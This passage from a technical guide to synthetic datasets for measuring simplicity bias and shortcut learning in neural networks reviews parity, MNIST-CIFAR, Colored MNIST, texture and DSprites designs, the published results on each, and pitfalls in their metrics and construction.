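and −1 otherwise. The first bit alone already helps predict the answer, and each longer product improves the prediction. Networks learned the shortcut and core staircases at the same time, whereas with parities they learned the shortcut first. Some methods for correcting shortcuts look for conflict examples among the early mistakes of a network, and these methods identified the conflict examples poorly in the staircase data.

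Designers should use staircases with an odd number of steps. With an even number, the sum can be zero, and the rule labels every such tie +1. One of Qiu and colleagues' main examples has a 14-step core feature. If the strings are uniformly random, about 21% of them are ties, and about 60% of the labels are +1.

The training procedure also affects results on these data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used the parity version with 10% conflict examples in the training set and 50% in the test set. Higher learning rates led to better test accuracy and more use of the core feature. If two architectures are each trained at only one learning rate, a difference between their results could therefore be partly due to the learning rates.

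### Noise in the bits

Noise can also affect every bit of the input. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, calculate the label from a clean string, then flip each bit independently with probability p. This ties predictivity to complexity. A parity of k hidden bits still indicates the right label with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)^k)/2.

If each hidden bit is flipped independently with probability p = 0.1, the parity still matches the label in 70% of strings with 4 hidden bits but only 55% of strings with 10. A network may then fail on the longer parity because the rule is more complex or because the data contain much less information about it. Flipping exactly one hidden bit in a chosen share of strings, as Paren does, keeps the two settings separate.

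Peters and colleagues trained each model 300 times at each noise level, varying the starting weights and settings. Transformers learned a parity of 4 bits among 20 from noisy strings more often than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. For this task, the team reported the share of networks that reached 95% accuracy on clean strings, which shows success and failure more clearly than an average does.

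Transformers usually did poorly on clean strings when the label was a randomly chosen function of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the best possible. For a parity, the original rule is still the best guess when some bits are wrong, but for most random functions, a simpler rule predicts the noisy data better. A network can therefore learn the best rule for its noisy training data and still do poorly on clean strings.

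To test for a simplicity bias more directly, the researchers built a function for which the original rule and a simpler one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the simpler rule. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded functions whose output often changes when a single bit is flipped, transformers could learn the original rule, but only when the strength of that term was within a narrow range. This is better evidence of a simplicity bias than the failures on random functions, though it comes from one function designed for the test, with fairly high noise.

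### Choosing between the generators

| Data | Predictivity setting | Availability or complexity setting | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | Share of noisy examples | Number of slabs | Slab width and linear accuracy change too |
| Gaussian latents | Mean of each latent | Amplification or nesting | Optimal weight on the shortcut may be negative |
| Joined parities | Share of strings with a reversed hidden bit | String length | Hidden and irrelevant bits increase together |
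| Core and shortcut in one string | λ for the shortcut, 100% for the core | Length and type of each feature | Even staircases unbalance the labels |
| Independent bit flips | Flip rate | Number of hidden bits | Longer parities become less predictive |

Gaussian latents are useful for studying availability, because amplification changes neither the optimal answers nor the shape of the boundary. Designers can study complexity with parities, since they can make the rule harder while keeping its predictivity fixed. A study of both availability and complexity could multiply the bits of one parity by a constant, which would amplify it without changing its rule.

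Learning a parity is somewhat like learning to recognise a truck, because a network has to find and combine the relevant bits or pixels and ignore the rest. Qiu and colleagues found similar learning curves on their Boolean data and on images that joined a digit to a vehicle. In both cases, the network learned the shortcut early and the core feature later.

But a network that has found only nine of a parity's ten hidden bits still can't predict the label better than chance, whereas a wheel or a windscreen is useful evidence of a vehicle on its own. Changing any one hidden bit also reverses the parity's label, while changing one pixel almost never turns a car into a truck. Networks probably find a long parity harder to discover than a visual feature that depends on as many inputs, so failing to learn the parity is weak evidence that they would fail to learn the visual feature. Staircases are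 more like images in that learning part of the rule already improves accuracy.

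## Joining two images: a digit beside a photograph

The digit-and-vehicle images replace an artificial rule with a real visual task, and the designer can still swap either feature without touching the other. To make the two-class set introduced by Shah and colleagues, the designer takes these steps:

1. Take the 0s and 1s from MNIST, which are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10, which are colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels.
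2. Pad each digit with black pixels, two on each side, so that it also measures 32 × 32.
3. Copy the digit into all three colour channels.
4. Stack a 0 and an automobile and label the result −1, or stack a 1 and a truck and label it +1. The joined image has 3 channels, 64 rows and 32 columns.
5. Build the test set in the same way from the test portions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Shah and colleagues give the sizes as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs of each class, so a two-class set of that size would have to use each photograph about five times. The figures may instead be imprecise, because they exactly match the sizes of the full ten-class CIFAR-10 sets. The paper doesn't say how the pairs were drawn. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the number of distinct photographs as well as joined images,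 because 10,000 photographs shown five times each contain less information about trucks than 50,000 different ones.

They trained using SGD with momentum of 0.9, a weight penalty of 0.00005, and a learning rate of 0.05 that they multiplied by 0.2 after every 30 epochs. They didn't augment the images, and they used the same stopping rule as for the slab data. A network that reads the digit well can reach a low loss quickly, so the rule may have ended training before the network learned much from the vehicles.

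### The 2020 results

Shah and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on three versions of the data. The second version changes the digits and the third changes the photographs. The table gives the AUC after redrawing the digits. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Network | 0 + automobile, 1 + truck | 1 + automobile, 4 + truck | 0 + airplane, 1 + ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
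| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Another table in the paper gives slightly lower values for the first version, from 0.50 to 0.52. When the researchers redrew the photographs instead, the AUC was 1.00 in every case. They also searched for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that flips a network's answers when added to any image. For DenseNet121, 99.3% of that change fell on the digit's pixels.

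These results show that the choice of classes mattered little, at least among these three. None of the versions made the digits hard or the photographs easy, so the results don't show how far apart in complexity the two features must be.

The single-feature control complicates the claim that the networks ignored an equally predictive feature. The designer's labels match the vehicle in every image, but GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% accuracy when classifying the vehicle from the photograph alone, while a linear model classified the digits with 99.9% accuracy. If their errors were independent, the odds on a conflict example would favour the digit by 0.999 × 0.046 to 0.001 × 0.954, or about 48 to 1. A classifier that combined the two predictions optimally would follow the digit on nearly every conflict example, so a digit-randomised accuracy of 50% doesn't show excessive reliance on the digit.

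The AUC is more informative because that classifier would still rank a truck above a car when both appear with the same digit. Redrawing the digits would leave its AUC at about 0.79, well above the 0.50 to 0.54 that Shah and colleagues measured. Unequal predictivity can therefore explain why the networks classified by the digit when the two features conflicted, but not why the vehicle had almost no effect on the ranking.

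This argument doesn't hold if a network never misreads a digit in training, because the vehicle then can't correct any errors and the optimal classifier can ignore it. That is nearly the case here. The slab data are better evidence that networks ignore a complex feature of equal predictive power, because networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100%. With joined images, a designer could make the two features closer in predictive power by putting the wrong digit on about 5% of the training images.

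*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) used the two-class set to test a remedy that finds predictive features in a network's early layers and erases them. Tiwari and Shenoy say that networks trained on these images entirely ignore the photograph. The networks' outputs are consistent with this, but the last-layer retraining described earlier suggests that such networks may still learn something about the vehicles.

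### Ten classes

A ten-class version can use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Each digit is paired with one class of photograph, so every 3, for example, appears beside a cat. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on such a set for 256 passes over the data. They then paired digits and photographs at random in the test images and trained a linear classifier on the network's last-layer activations to predict the photograph's class.

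The classifier identified the photograph's class with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with around 90% for a network trained with the same recipe on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. It identified the digit with about 99% accuracy. Training with a perfectly predictive digit therefore left much less information about the photographs in the last layer, though 45% is still far above the 10% expected by chance.

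Their experiment tests an idea from a theory of two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the hidden units turn towards a few data-dependent directions, and the units that line up with these directions outgrow the rest. For one kind of data with an exclusive-or pattern, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the final network keeps only those directions, assuming that a four-unit version of the network converges as it did in their simulations. If something similar happens in larger networks, long training should make the photograph harder to recover.

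They found some support for this. Between passes 64 and 256, the linear classifier's accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 points when they put a small penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs had probably become fainter without disappearing. When the wrong digit appeared in 5% of the training images, the network still relied mainly on the digits, but the late drop in accuracy disappeared. Anyone comparing networks should therefore report how long each one trained, and ideally test them at several points in training.

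Tsoy and Konstantinov also mirrored training images at random, a common way to add variety to photographs. In a joined image, this mirrors the digit too, which turns some digits into shapes that never occur in the test set. The digits remained easy to decode here, but mirroring only the photograph would be cleaner.

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) used a different network and test on ten-class data. One ResNet-18 processed the digit and another the photograph. Each produced 512 numbers, and a single linear layer predicted the class from all 1,024. To test the photographs alone, the researchers replaced the digit's 512 numbers with their averages over all MNIST images.

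| Training | Test accuracy with the digit averaged out |
|---|---|
| Digits and photographs matched | 51.92% |
| Same network, last layer retrained with shuffled digits | 65.10% |
| Whole network trained with shuffled digits | 88.52% |

With the photograph averaged out instead, the first network reached 97.44%. It relied more on the digits but had also learned to use the photographs to some extent. Retraining the last layer closed 13 points of the 37-point gap between the first and last rows. The remaining gap of about 23 points suggests that the last layer was not the only problem and that the network for photographs had learned less than it could have.

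Like the blanking test described earlier, the averaged test measures only what a network can do when the digit provides no information, so the 51.92% doesn't mean that this network followed the photograph on half of the conflict examples.

Using a separate network for each half may also matter. In a single network, the digit and photograph share filters and have to fit into the same last-layer activations. This could be why the photographs were easier to recover here (65%) than in Tsoy and Konstantinov's network (45%). But the two experiments also differed in starting weights, augmentation and the data used to retrain the last layer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

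### Other blocks and collages

A designer can replace the photograph with a simpler image to narrow the difference in complexity between the two halves. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, is convenient because its images have the same size and greyscale format as MNIST digits, so differences in colour and padding can't explain which half a network uses. The designer still has to rank the two features by complexity and train a control on each.

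A collage extends the design to four images in a two-by-two grid, such as a digit, a garment, a house number and a vehicle. If each block shows one of two classes, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but the training set contains only the two in which every block matches the label. To test one block, the designer keeps it matched to the label and picks the other three at random. A network that uses only the digit scores 100% on the digit's test and 50% on the other three tests.

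These scores show which block the network relies on most but don't rank the others. To find which block ranks second, the designer can redraw the digits in the training set as well and train a new network. Repeating this once more gives the full order if each network relies on a single block. To test whether a method learns several features, the designer can stop after the first network and report all four scores.

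### When the simple feature narrows the choice

In all these sets, the digit alone determines, or nearly determines, the label in training. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) instead uses sets in which one feature only narrows the label down to a group and the other determines it, a design Du calls "imbalanced label coupling". The component images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of black images with one white corner, called patches. Each label had 5,000 training examples, and the test set had 1,000 examples of every combination of the selected classes, including combinations absent from training.

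| Design | Combinations in training | Label given by | AHCA | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit 1 with automobile or cat; digit 2 with dog or truck | Photograph | 93.65% | 49.35% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Automobile with digit 1 or 2; cat with digit 7 or 9 | Digit | 0.93% | 99.24% |
| Patch-MNIST | Upper-left corner with digit 1 or 2; lower-right with digit 7 or 9 | Digit | 78.05% | 49.96% |
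| MNIST-Patch | Digit 1 with upper-left or upper-right corner; digit 2 with lower-left or lower-right | Patch | 0.00% | 100.00% |

PCS, the prediction consistency score, is simply accuracy on these test images, averaged over the labels. AHCA, the average hierarchical classification accuracy, measures how consistently a network chooses among the labels in one group. For a group of g labels, Du calculates

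(a − 1/g)/(1 − 1/g),

where a is the share of images that receive the most common answer within the group. With two labels, this is 2a − 1. (The printed formula has "arg max", which would return a label, where it needs the maximum count.)

In the MNIST-CIFAR design, the photograph alone is enough to determine all four labels. The trained ResNet-18 nevertheless answered "automobile" or "cat" on 99.73% of the test images with a digit 1, whatever the photograph showed. When such an image contained a dog, the answer was "cat" 99% of the time. Du represents this as a decision tree. The digit first narrows the answer to two labels, and the photograph then selects one of them:

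- With a digit 1, an animal gets the answer "cat" and a vehicle gets "automobile".
- With a digit 2, an animal gets the answer "dog" and a vehicle gets "truck".

The two-class set could not reveal this. The digit alone determines the class in that set, so a network that follows the digit may appear unable to use photographs at all. Here, the network still prefers the digit but also uses the photograph well. Its errors are evidence of this, because a network that had learned nothing about photographs wouldn't consistently call dogs cats.

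But the results don't show that the network processes the digit first, because the tree describes only the network's outputs. Each group contains one animal and one vehicle, so the training label depends on which of the two digits appears and whether the photograph shows an animal. A network that first recognised an animal and then used the digit to choose between "cat" and "dog" would give the same answers, as would one that combined the two facts in a single step.

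Using the digit could also raise the network's accuracy. A network trained only on the photographs chose the correct label out of four 87.75% of the time, but it distinguished animals from vehicles 98.30% of the time. A classifier that combined this easier distinction with the digit could therefore reach about 98% on ordinary test data, roughly ten points more than the network trained only on photographs.

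Patch-MNIST is better evidence of an excessive preference for the patch. In the CIFAR-MNIST design, the network classified the same four digits with 99.24% accuracy, so a patch could have improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yet in the Patch-MNIST test, every predicted label belonged to the group indicated by the patch. Most 7s and 9s with the upper-left patch were labeled 2, which they resemble more than they resemble a 1.

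The CIFAR-MNIST and MNIST-Patch designs reverse the roles, so that the complex feature marks the group and the simple one determines the label. The networks could have used both features, but their predictions matched the simple one almost perfectly. Comparing the two arrangements shows that the networks did not just rely on whichever feature marked the groups.

### Reading Du's two scores

A high AHCA can be misleading because AHCA measures consistency, whether or not the answers are right. A network that answered "cat" to every digit 1 and "dog" to every digit 2 would have an AHCA of 100% without using the photographs. Its PCS would be 25%, because it would be right on only two of the eight combinations. A network that followed the tree would be right on four, for a PCS of 50%. The measured PCS of 49.35% therefore supports the tree, but the AHCA alone doesn't.

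A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the network could be guessing within the group or ignoring the groups. In MNIST-Patch the network ignores the groups, and the score appears to be +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they disagree, which cancel to give exactly 0. This reading assumes a separate score for every combination of features. The definition leaves that unclear, but the assumption reproduces the reported values.

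For MNIST-CIFAR, the AHCA adds little to the network's accuracy at separating animals from vehicles. Du reports an accuracy of 96.83%, and 2 × 0.9683 − 1 is 93.66%, almost exactly the AHCA. A table showing how often the network gave each answer to each combination would be easier to read.

Du also retrained the last layer of the MNIST-CIFAR network on images whose digits and photographs varied independently. Accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, well below the 87.75% from photographs alone. Du suggests that very strong shortcuts may make the intermediate layers lose information. A simpler possibility is that the network never learned to tell cats from dogs, because the digit was enough to predict the label throughout training.

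Another dataset has three levels: a patch, a digit and a photograph. One patch appeared with the digits 1 and 2, another with 5 and 9, and each digit appeared with two kinds of photograph, giving eight labels. The network's answers followed the patch, then the digit, then the photograph. The patch was largely redundant, because the digit already identified everything that the patch did. Du found similar patterns in a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, but warns that such extreme hierarchies may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

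Changing the groups would make the two-level design more informative. If digit 1 accompanied cats and dogs, and digit 2 accompanied automobiles and trucks, the network would have to learn both difficult distinctions, cat from dog and automobile from truck. The digit and the photograph would each indicate whether the class was an animal or a vehicle. If the network then labeled a truck beside a digit 1 as "cat" or "dog", that would show that the digit had determined the group, while "truck" or "automobile" would show that the photograph had.

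### Choices for a new set

Stacking gives each image its own region, so the designer can change one without changing the other. Early filters in a convolutional network combine the two only near the join. Du instead added the digit as a fourth channel behind the photograph's three colour channels, giving a 4 × 32 × 32 image. The designer can still swap either the digit or the photograph, but the network's first layer combines them at every position. Addepalli and colleagues used separate networks, which keep the two images apart until the last layer. Stacking is the best default because it works with ordinary three-channel networks and makes results easier to compare with the 2020 ones.

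**Order and contrast.** Whether the digit is above or below the photograph should make little difference to a convolutional network, but a network that processes positions differently could rely more on one half. The designer can check this by training some networks with the order reversed. The order should stay the same within each training set, because the digit would be harder to find if its position varied from image to image. Digits have much stronger contrast than most photographs, which may make them more available. The designer should report how the brightness values were scaled and repeat the experiment with fainter digits.

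**Number of classes.** With two classes, conflict examples are easy to interpret, because an answer that doesn't match the photograph must match the digit. A model can also reach high accuracy on the photographs alone. Ten classes provide five times as many distinct photographs and make lucky guesses rarer, but they also make the photographs harder to classify, which widens the gap in predictivity between the two features. Two classes are usually enough for a first experiment, with a ten-class set as a check.

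The designer can join each photograph to one digit permanently, or choose a new digit of the right class each time the photograph appears. MNIST has about 12,700 training images of 0s and 1s, so the second method allows about 63 million different joined images, though they contain only 10,000 different photographs. This variety makes it harder for a network to memorise particular combinations. The first method gives a fixed number of training examples, which is useful for studying how preferences change with the amount of data. With either method, the designer should divide the original digits and photographs into training, validation and test sets before joining them.

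## Placing a colour, patch or texture cue within one image

In a joined image, each feature has its own pixels. A designer can instead put both features in one picture, by colouring a digit, adding a bright pixel at the edge or blurring a photograph. Many natural shortcuts, such as the grass around a cow, are like this. But the two features often share pixels, so changing one can alter the other. Blur, for example, can act as a cue, but it also removes detail that a network needs to recognise a truck. If accuracy falls when the designer changes the blur, the network may have relied on the cue, or the truck may have become harder to recognise.

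To tell these apart, the designer can train a control network on images with randomly assigned cues and measure how well it recognises the complex feature with each cue. If the control network recognises trucks about equally well with every cue, a drop in accuracy in the main experiment is probably due to reliance on the cue.

### Colored MNIST and its arithmetic

The best-known set of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The recipe makes two training sets, called environments, and a test set:

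1. Give each digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9.
2. Reverse that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then reverse the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test set.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the original code uses images of 14 × 14 pixels with two colour channels. *Fishr* (2021) gives the other settings, including 390 units per hidden layer, 501 passes through the data and batches of 25,000 images (half the training set).

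The digit's shape has a predictivity of 75%, because step 2 reverses a quarter of the labels. The colour's predictivity is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. When shape and colour point to different labels, the odds favour the colour by 17 to 9 (0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75). The optimal classifier for the combined training data therefore uses only the colour. It scores 85% in training and 10% on the test set, where the colour is usually wrong.

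A network that relies on colour in these data is using the better predictor, so its reliance on colour is not evidence of simplicity bias. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made colour the better predictor to test a training method meant to find a rule that holds in both environments. They state that any method that only minimises training error will tend to use the colour.

Their ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set. Its training score is above 85%, so it must have memorised some training images. On the test set, it seems to have relied on colour slightly less than the optimal classifier would. If the network departs from the colour only when shape and colour disagree, its test accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65s, where s is the share of those images on which it follows the shape. A score of 17.1% then means that it followed the shape on about 11% of them and the colour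 on 89%. Its reliance on colour was 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78, while the optimal classifier's is 1, so its shortcut bias was about −0.2.

To test for simplicity bias, shape must predict the label better than colour does. If step 2 reverses 10% of the labels and step 3 reverses 20% of the colours, shape predicts the label in 90% of images and colour in 80%, so the optimal classifier follows the shape. Barsbey and colleagues used a version in which shape always gives the right label and colour does not match the label in 2.5% of the training images.

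The order of steps 2 and 3 is easy to get wrong. If the designer copies the colour from the preliminary label and reverses 10% of the colours, the colour matches the final label only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. Shape is then the better predictor, and colour adds nothing once the shape is known.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that a coloured digit image has exactly the same information as the digit and its colour taken separately. But a red 7 and a green 7 activate different input channels, and a fully connected network has separate weights for each channel. If every 7 in training were red, the network might misread a green 7 because it had never learned to recognise a 7 in the green channel. The noise in Colored MNIST prevents this because it puts digits from both classes in both colours into the training set.

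A network can also learn the shape. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one on greyscale images, and it scored 73.0% on the test set, where the maximum is 75%. This means it put about 96% of the digits in the right group. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds a control that receives only the colour, and a version in which colour is the core feature and shape is the shortcut.

### A single pixel or a textured background

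*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) added two other cues to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single bright pixel on the left border indicated the class, and the test images had no such pixel. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture, and the test images paired textures and digits at random.

| Network and training loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, textures randomised |
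|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, added loss terms | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All of these networks had training errors below 1%. An invertible network keeps enough information in its activations to reconstruct the input exactly. The added terms penalise class information in activations that the network does not use for its answer. The paper reports improvements of up to 38% on the pixel set, but that figure compares a ResNet with an invertible network. On the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 points on the pixel set and 14 points on the texture set.

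The two columns also measure different things. Removing the pixel is a blanking test, which measures how well the network classifies digits without the cue. Randomising the textures creates conflict examples. With ten classes, the formula given earlier turns the ResNet's 12.2% accuracy into about 2.4% on conflict examples, assuming it classified all the congruent ones correctly. Moving the pixel to another class's position, instead of removing it, would make the pixel test comparable.

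The pixel is in the margin, so moving it leaves the digit intact. A background texture surrounds the digit and can hide its edges, so the control with random textures is more important. Small cues also affect the classification of images other than handwritten digits. Hermann and colleagues cite Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) as evidence that networks may classify images by individual diagnostic pixels instead of larger-scale content. The white corners in Du's Patch-MNIST and the watermarks of Marty and colleagues are slightly larger cues of the same kind.

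### Corruption as the cue

Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each class of photograph with a type of corruption, such as noise or blur. The object is the core feature and the corruption is the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues made 10% of the training set conflict examples, so the corruption has a predictivity of 90%.

As with the vehicles in the joined images, a network may be unable to use the object's full predictivity. Tsoy and Konstantinov's ResNet-18 reached only about 90% accuracy even on undamaged photographs, so the corruption could predict the label about as well as the network could from the object. Before calling a preference for the corruption excessive, the designer should train a control on randomly corrupted photographs and compare its accuracy with 90%.

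Some corruptions also hide more of the object than others. If a network relies on the object in lightly damaged images and on the corruption in heavily damaged ones, the difference may come from how visible the object is. Seeing this pattern requires separate results for each type of corruption rather than a single average. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates had the same benefit on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Colored MNIST as on the parity data.

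### Three properties of one object

Hermann and Lampinen used the Trifeature set for their experiments on colour, shape and texture. Each 224 × 224 pixel image contains one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and has no background cue. The generator draws the shape inside a 128 × 128 pixel square, rotates it by up to 45 degrees in either direction and puts it at a random position. It rotates the texture separately. A 10 × 10 pixel region is enough to identify any texture, so the textures remain recognisable in every shape. The set contains 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

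Hermann and Lampinen correlated two features by pairing each value of one with a value of the other, such as triangles with red, and choosing how often the pairing held. At a setting of 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest have other colours, while at 1 every triangle is red. They trained on seven values of each feature and kept three for validation. When the pairing always holds, seven pairs and seven values of the third feature give 49 combinations, and 100 versions of each make the 4,900 training images they used. They treat a setting of 0.1 as uncorrelated, which is right for ten values, but with seven, independent features would match about 14% of the time.

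When two features predicted the label equally well, the one that was easier to decode before training was still easier to decode afterwards. The other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. In AlexNet, this happened to shape when colour also predicted the label, and to texture when shape also predicted it.

They also trained networks to report one feature while a second feature agreed with it only some of the time. The second feature usually became harder to decode than in the untrained network, by about the same amount at most levels of correlation. It became slightly easier to decode only when the two features agreed 90% of the time. A moderately predictive cue may therefore be no easier to decode from the activations than an irrelevant one.

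These image experiments show which feature a probe can read from the activations, not which one determines the answer. They also cover only two pairs, colour with shape and shape with texture, so random guesses would predict both results correctly a quarter of the time. Two architectures gave the same results, which makes coincidence less likely, but a test on conflict examples would be more direct. The designer can easily run one because the full set contains every combination. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) later used the set to test whether a network learns information that is available only from two inputs together.

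Hermann and Lampinen tested the network's outputs in their experiment on 32-bit strings. They labelled half of the examples 1 and the rest 0. Each half of the string carried one feature. To set the feature's value, they copied the label and flipped the copy with probability one minus the feature's predictivity. They then drew 16 bits at random from the combinations that gave the feature that value. In the difficult half, the feature was the parity of the first two bits. The training set had 256 examples, and the network had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. To measure reliance on one feature, they made the other uninformative.

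The network could learn both features, since it relied on the difficult one when the easy one had low predictivity. When the easy feature was 65% predictive and the difficult one 90%, the network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the difficult one. When the network relied more on the easy feature despite its lower predictivity, even a nonlinear decoder trained on 2,048 examples could recover little of the difficult one. The network seems to have discarded most of the difficult feature rather than storing it in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

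### Texture against shape

Researchers use "texture" for several properties. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compares three of them.

| Images | "Shape" | "Texture" |
|---|---|---|
| Style-transferred photographs | The object in one photograph, such as a knife | The surface appearance of another, such as elephant skin |
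| Navon letters | A large letter | The small letters that form it |
| ImageNet-C | The class of the photograph | The type of corruption |

The style-transferred set by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues has 1,200 images. An algorithm made each one by combining the content of one photograph with the style of another, using 16 shape classes and 16 texture classes. The usual measure is "shape bias", the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

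Shape bias can leave out many images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. It matched neither on the other 40%. Style transfer may have made those objects unrecognisable, so the designer should report all three percentages.

Navon letters, which are large letters made of small copies of a different letter, allow a cleaner comparison because the shape and texture differ only in scale. The set has every pair of different letters at five positions, or 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images, each rotated by up to 45 degrees. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained some networks to identify the large letter and others to identify the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples and in less time.

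This result is evidence that convolutional networks can learn shape, but it comes from single-feature controls, so it does not show which letter a network would use if both predicted the label. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith attribute the preference for texture mostly to the data used in ImageNet training, including the random cropping of photographs. With milder cropping, altered colours, blur, noise and longer training, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. A claim that networks prefer texture therefore needs to specify the kind of texture and the training data.

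### A circle and a square

Hermann and colleagues also turned their Gaussian latents into pictures to vary a feature's area without changing its predictivity. Each 224 × 224 pixel image contains a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions. The shortcut latent sets the circle's colour, and the core latent sets the square's. The basic shape size is 400 pixels, and the circle can be up to five times larger.

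Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut bias grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the networks remained biased towards it even when its colour was the less predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues note that Wolff and Wolff (2022) had found a similar preference for the larger of two objects with opposing labels.

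One possible cause is that the networks partly averaged colour over the whole image. Averaging doesn't require telling the circle from the square, and it gives a circle with four times the square's area four times the weight. If colour varies in proportion to the latent and both features are equally predictive, a network that used only the average would follow the circle on seven eighths of the conflict probes. Its reliance would be 0.75, while the optimal reliance is 0. The designer could check for this by adding a large third object of random colour, which would change the average but not the colours of the circle and square.

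Area is not the only influence on availability, since the single pixel used by Jacobsen and colleagues was also an effective cue. Its blank surroundings and small set of fixed positions helped. To measure the effect of area, a designer should therefore keep contrast and placement the same for both features.

### Many cues at once

A set with two cues can only show which of the two a network prefers. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave networks several at once. They used DSprites, a set of simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation and position, and added four colours. For each experiment, the designer takes these steps:

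1. Choose K cues and give each the same number of values, L. For colour, shape, size and orientation with three values each, K = 4 and L = 3.
2. Number the values of each cue from 1 to L.
3. Train only on images in which every cue has the same number, and use that number as the label. Other properties, such as position, vary at random.
4. Test on all L^K combinations, and measure how often the answer matches each cue's number.

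With four cues and three values, there are 81 combinations, of which training includes only three. The accuracy for cue k is

acc_k = (1/L^K) Σ P(f(x) = i_k),

where i_k is the cue's number and the sum runs over all the combinations. (The paper prints a small k in the exponent, but the average needs K, the number of cues.) A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L, or 33.3%, for every other cue. No single image can separate all four cues, because with three values at least two of them must agree, so the test has to average over combinations.

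Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random initialisations. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other cues, while the ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When colour was removed from the set of cues, size took its place.

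They compared this ranking with each cue's complexity, measured as the number of parameters a ResNet20 needed to fit that cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. No network they tried could fit orientation, even with 273,000 parameters. This order matches the ResNet20's preferences, and the measure isn't circular because it uses one cue at a time.

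Another measurement ranked shape ahead of size, the reverse of their order in the other two rankings. The researchers started from a network that used one cue, disturbed its weights and retrained it on the images where all the cues agree. Networks that used colour kept using it after the largest disturbances, followed by those that used shape, size and orientation, in that order.

The experiment makes the cues equally predictive but doesn't make their values equally easy to distinguish, so the ranking also depends on the values chosen. Colour might have come last if the experiment had used three similar shades of red instead of red, green and blue. For orientation, the difficulty is that a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Scimeca and colleagues merged orientations that look identical, but the rule for reading an orientation still depends on the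 shape.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with two values each for ethnicity, gender and age. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue accounted for all their answers. The researchers suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Combining the three cues could produce a similar result, because a majority vote among three independent two-valued cues matches each of them only 75% of the time. A table of answers for all eight combinations of cue values would help distinguish these explanations.

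### When to overlay a cue and when to join two images

Joined images are better for comparing a simple feature with a complex one, because the designer can swap either without damaging the other. An overlaid cue is better for studying two properties of the same object, such as colour and shape. It also suits studies of marks, backgrounds and image quality, comparisons of many cues, and pretrained networks that expect a single picture of a standard size.

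| Overlaid cue | Effect on the complex feature | What to check |
|---|---|---|
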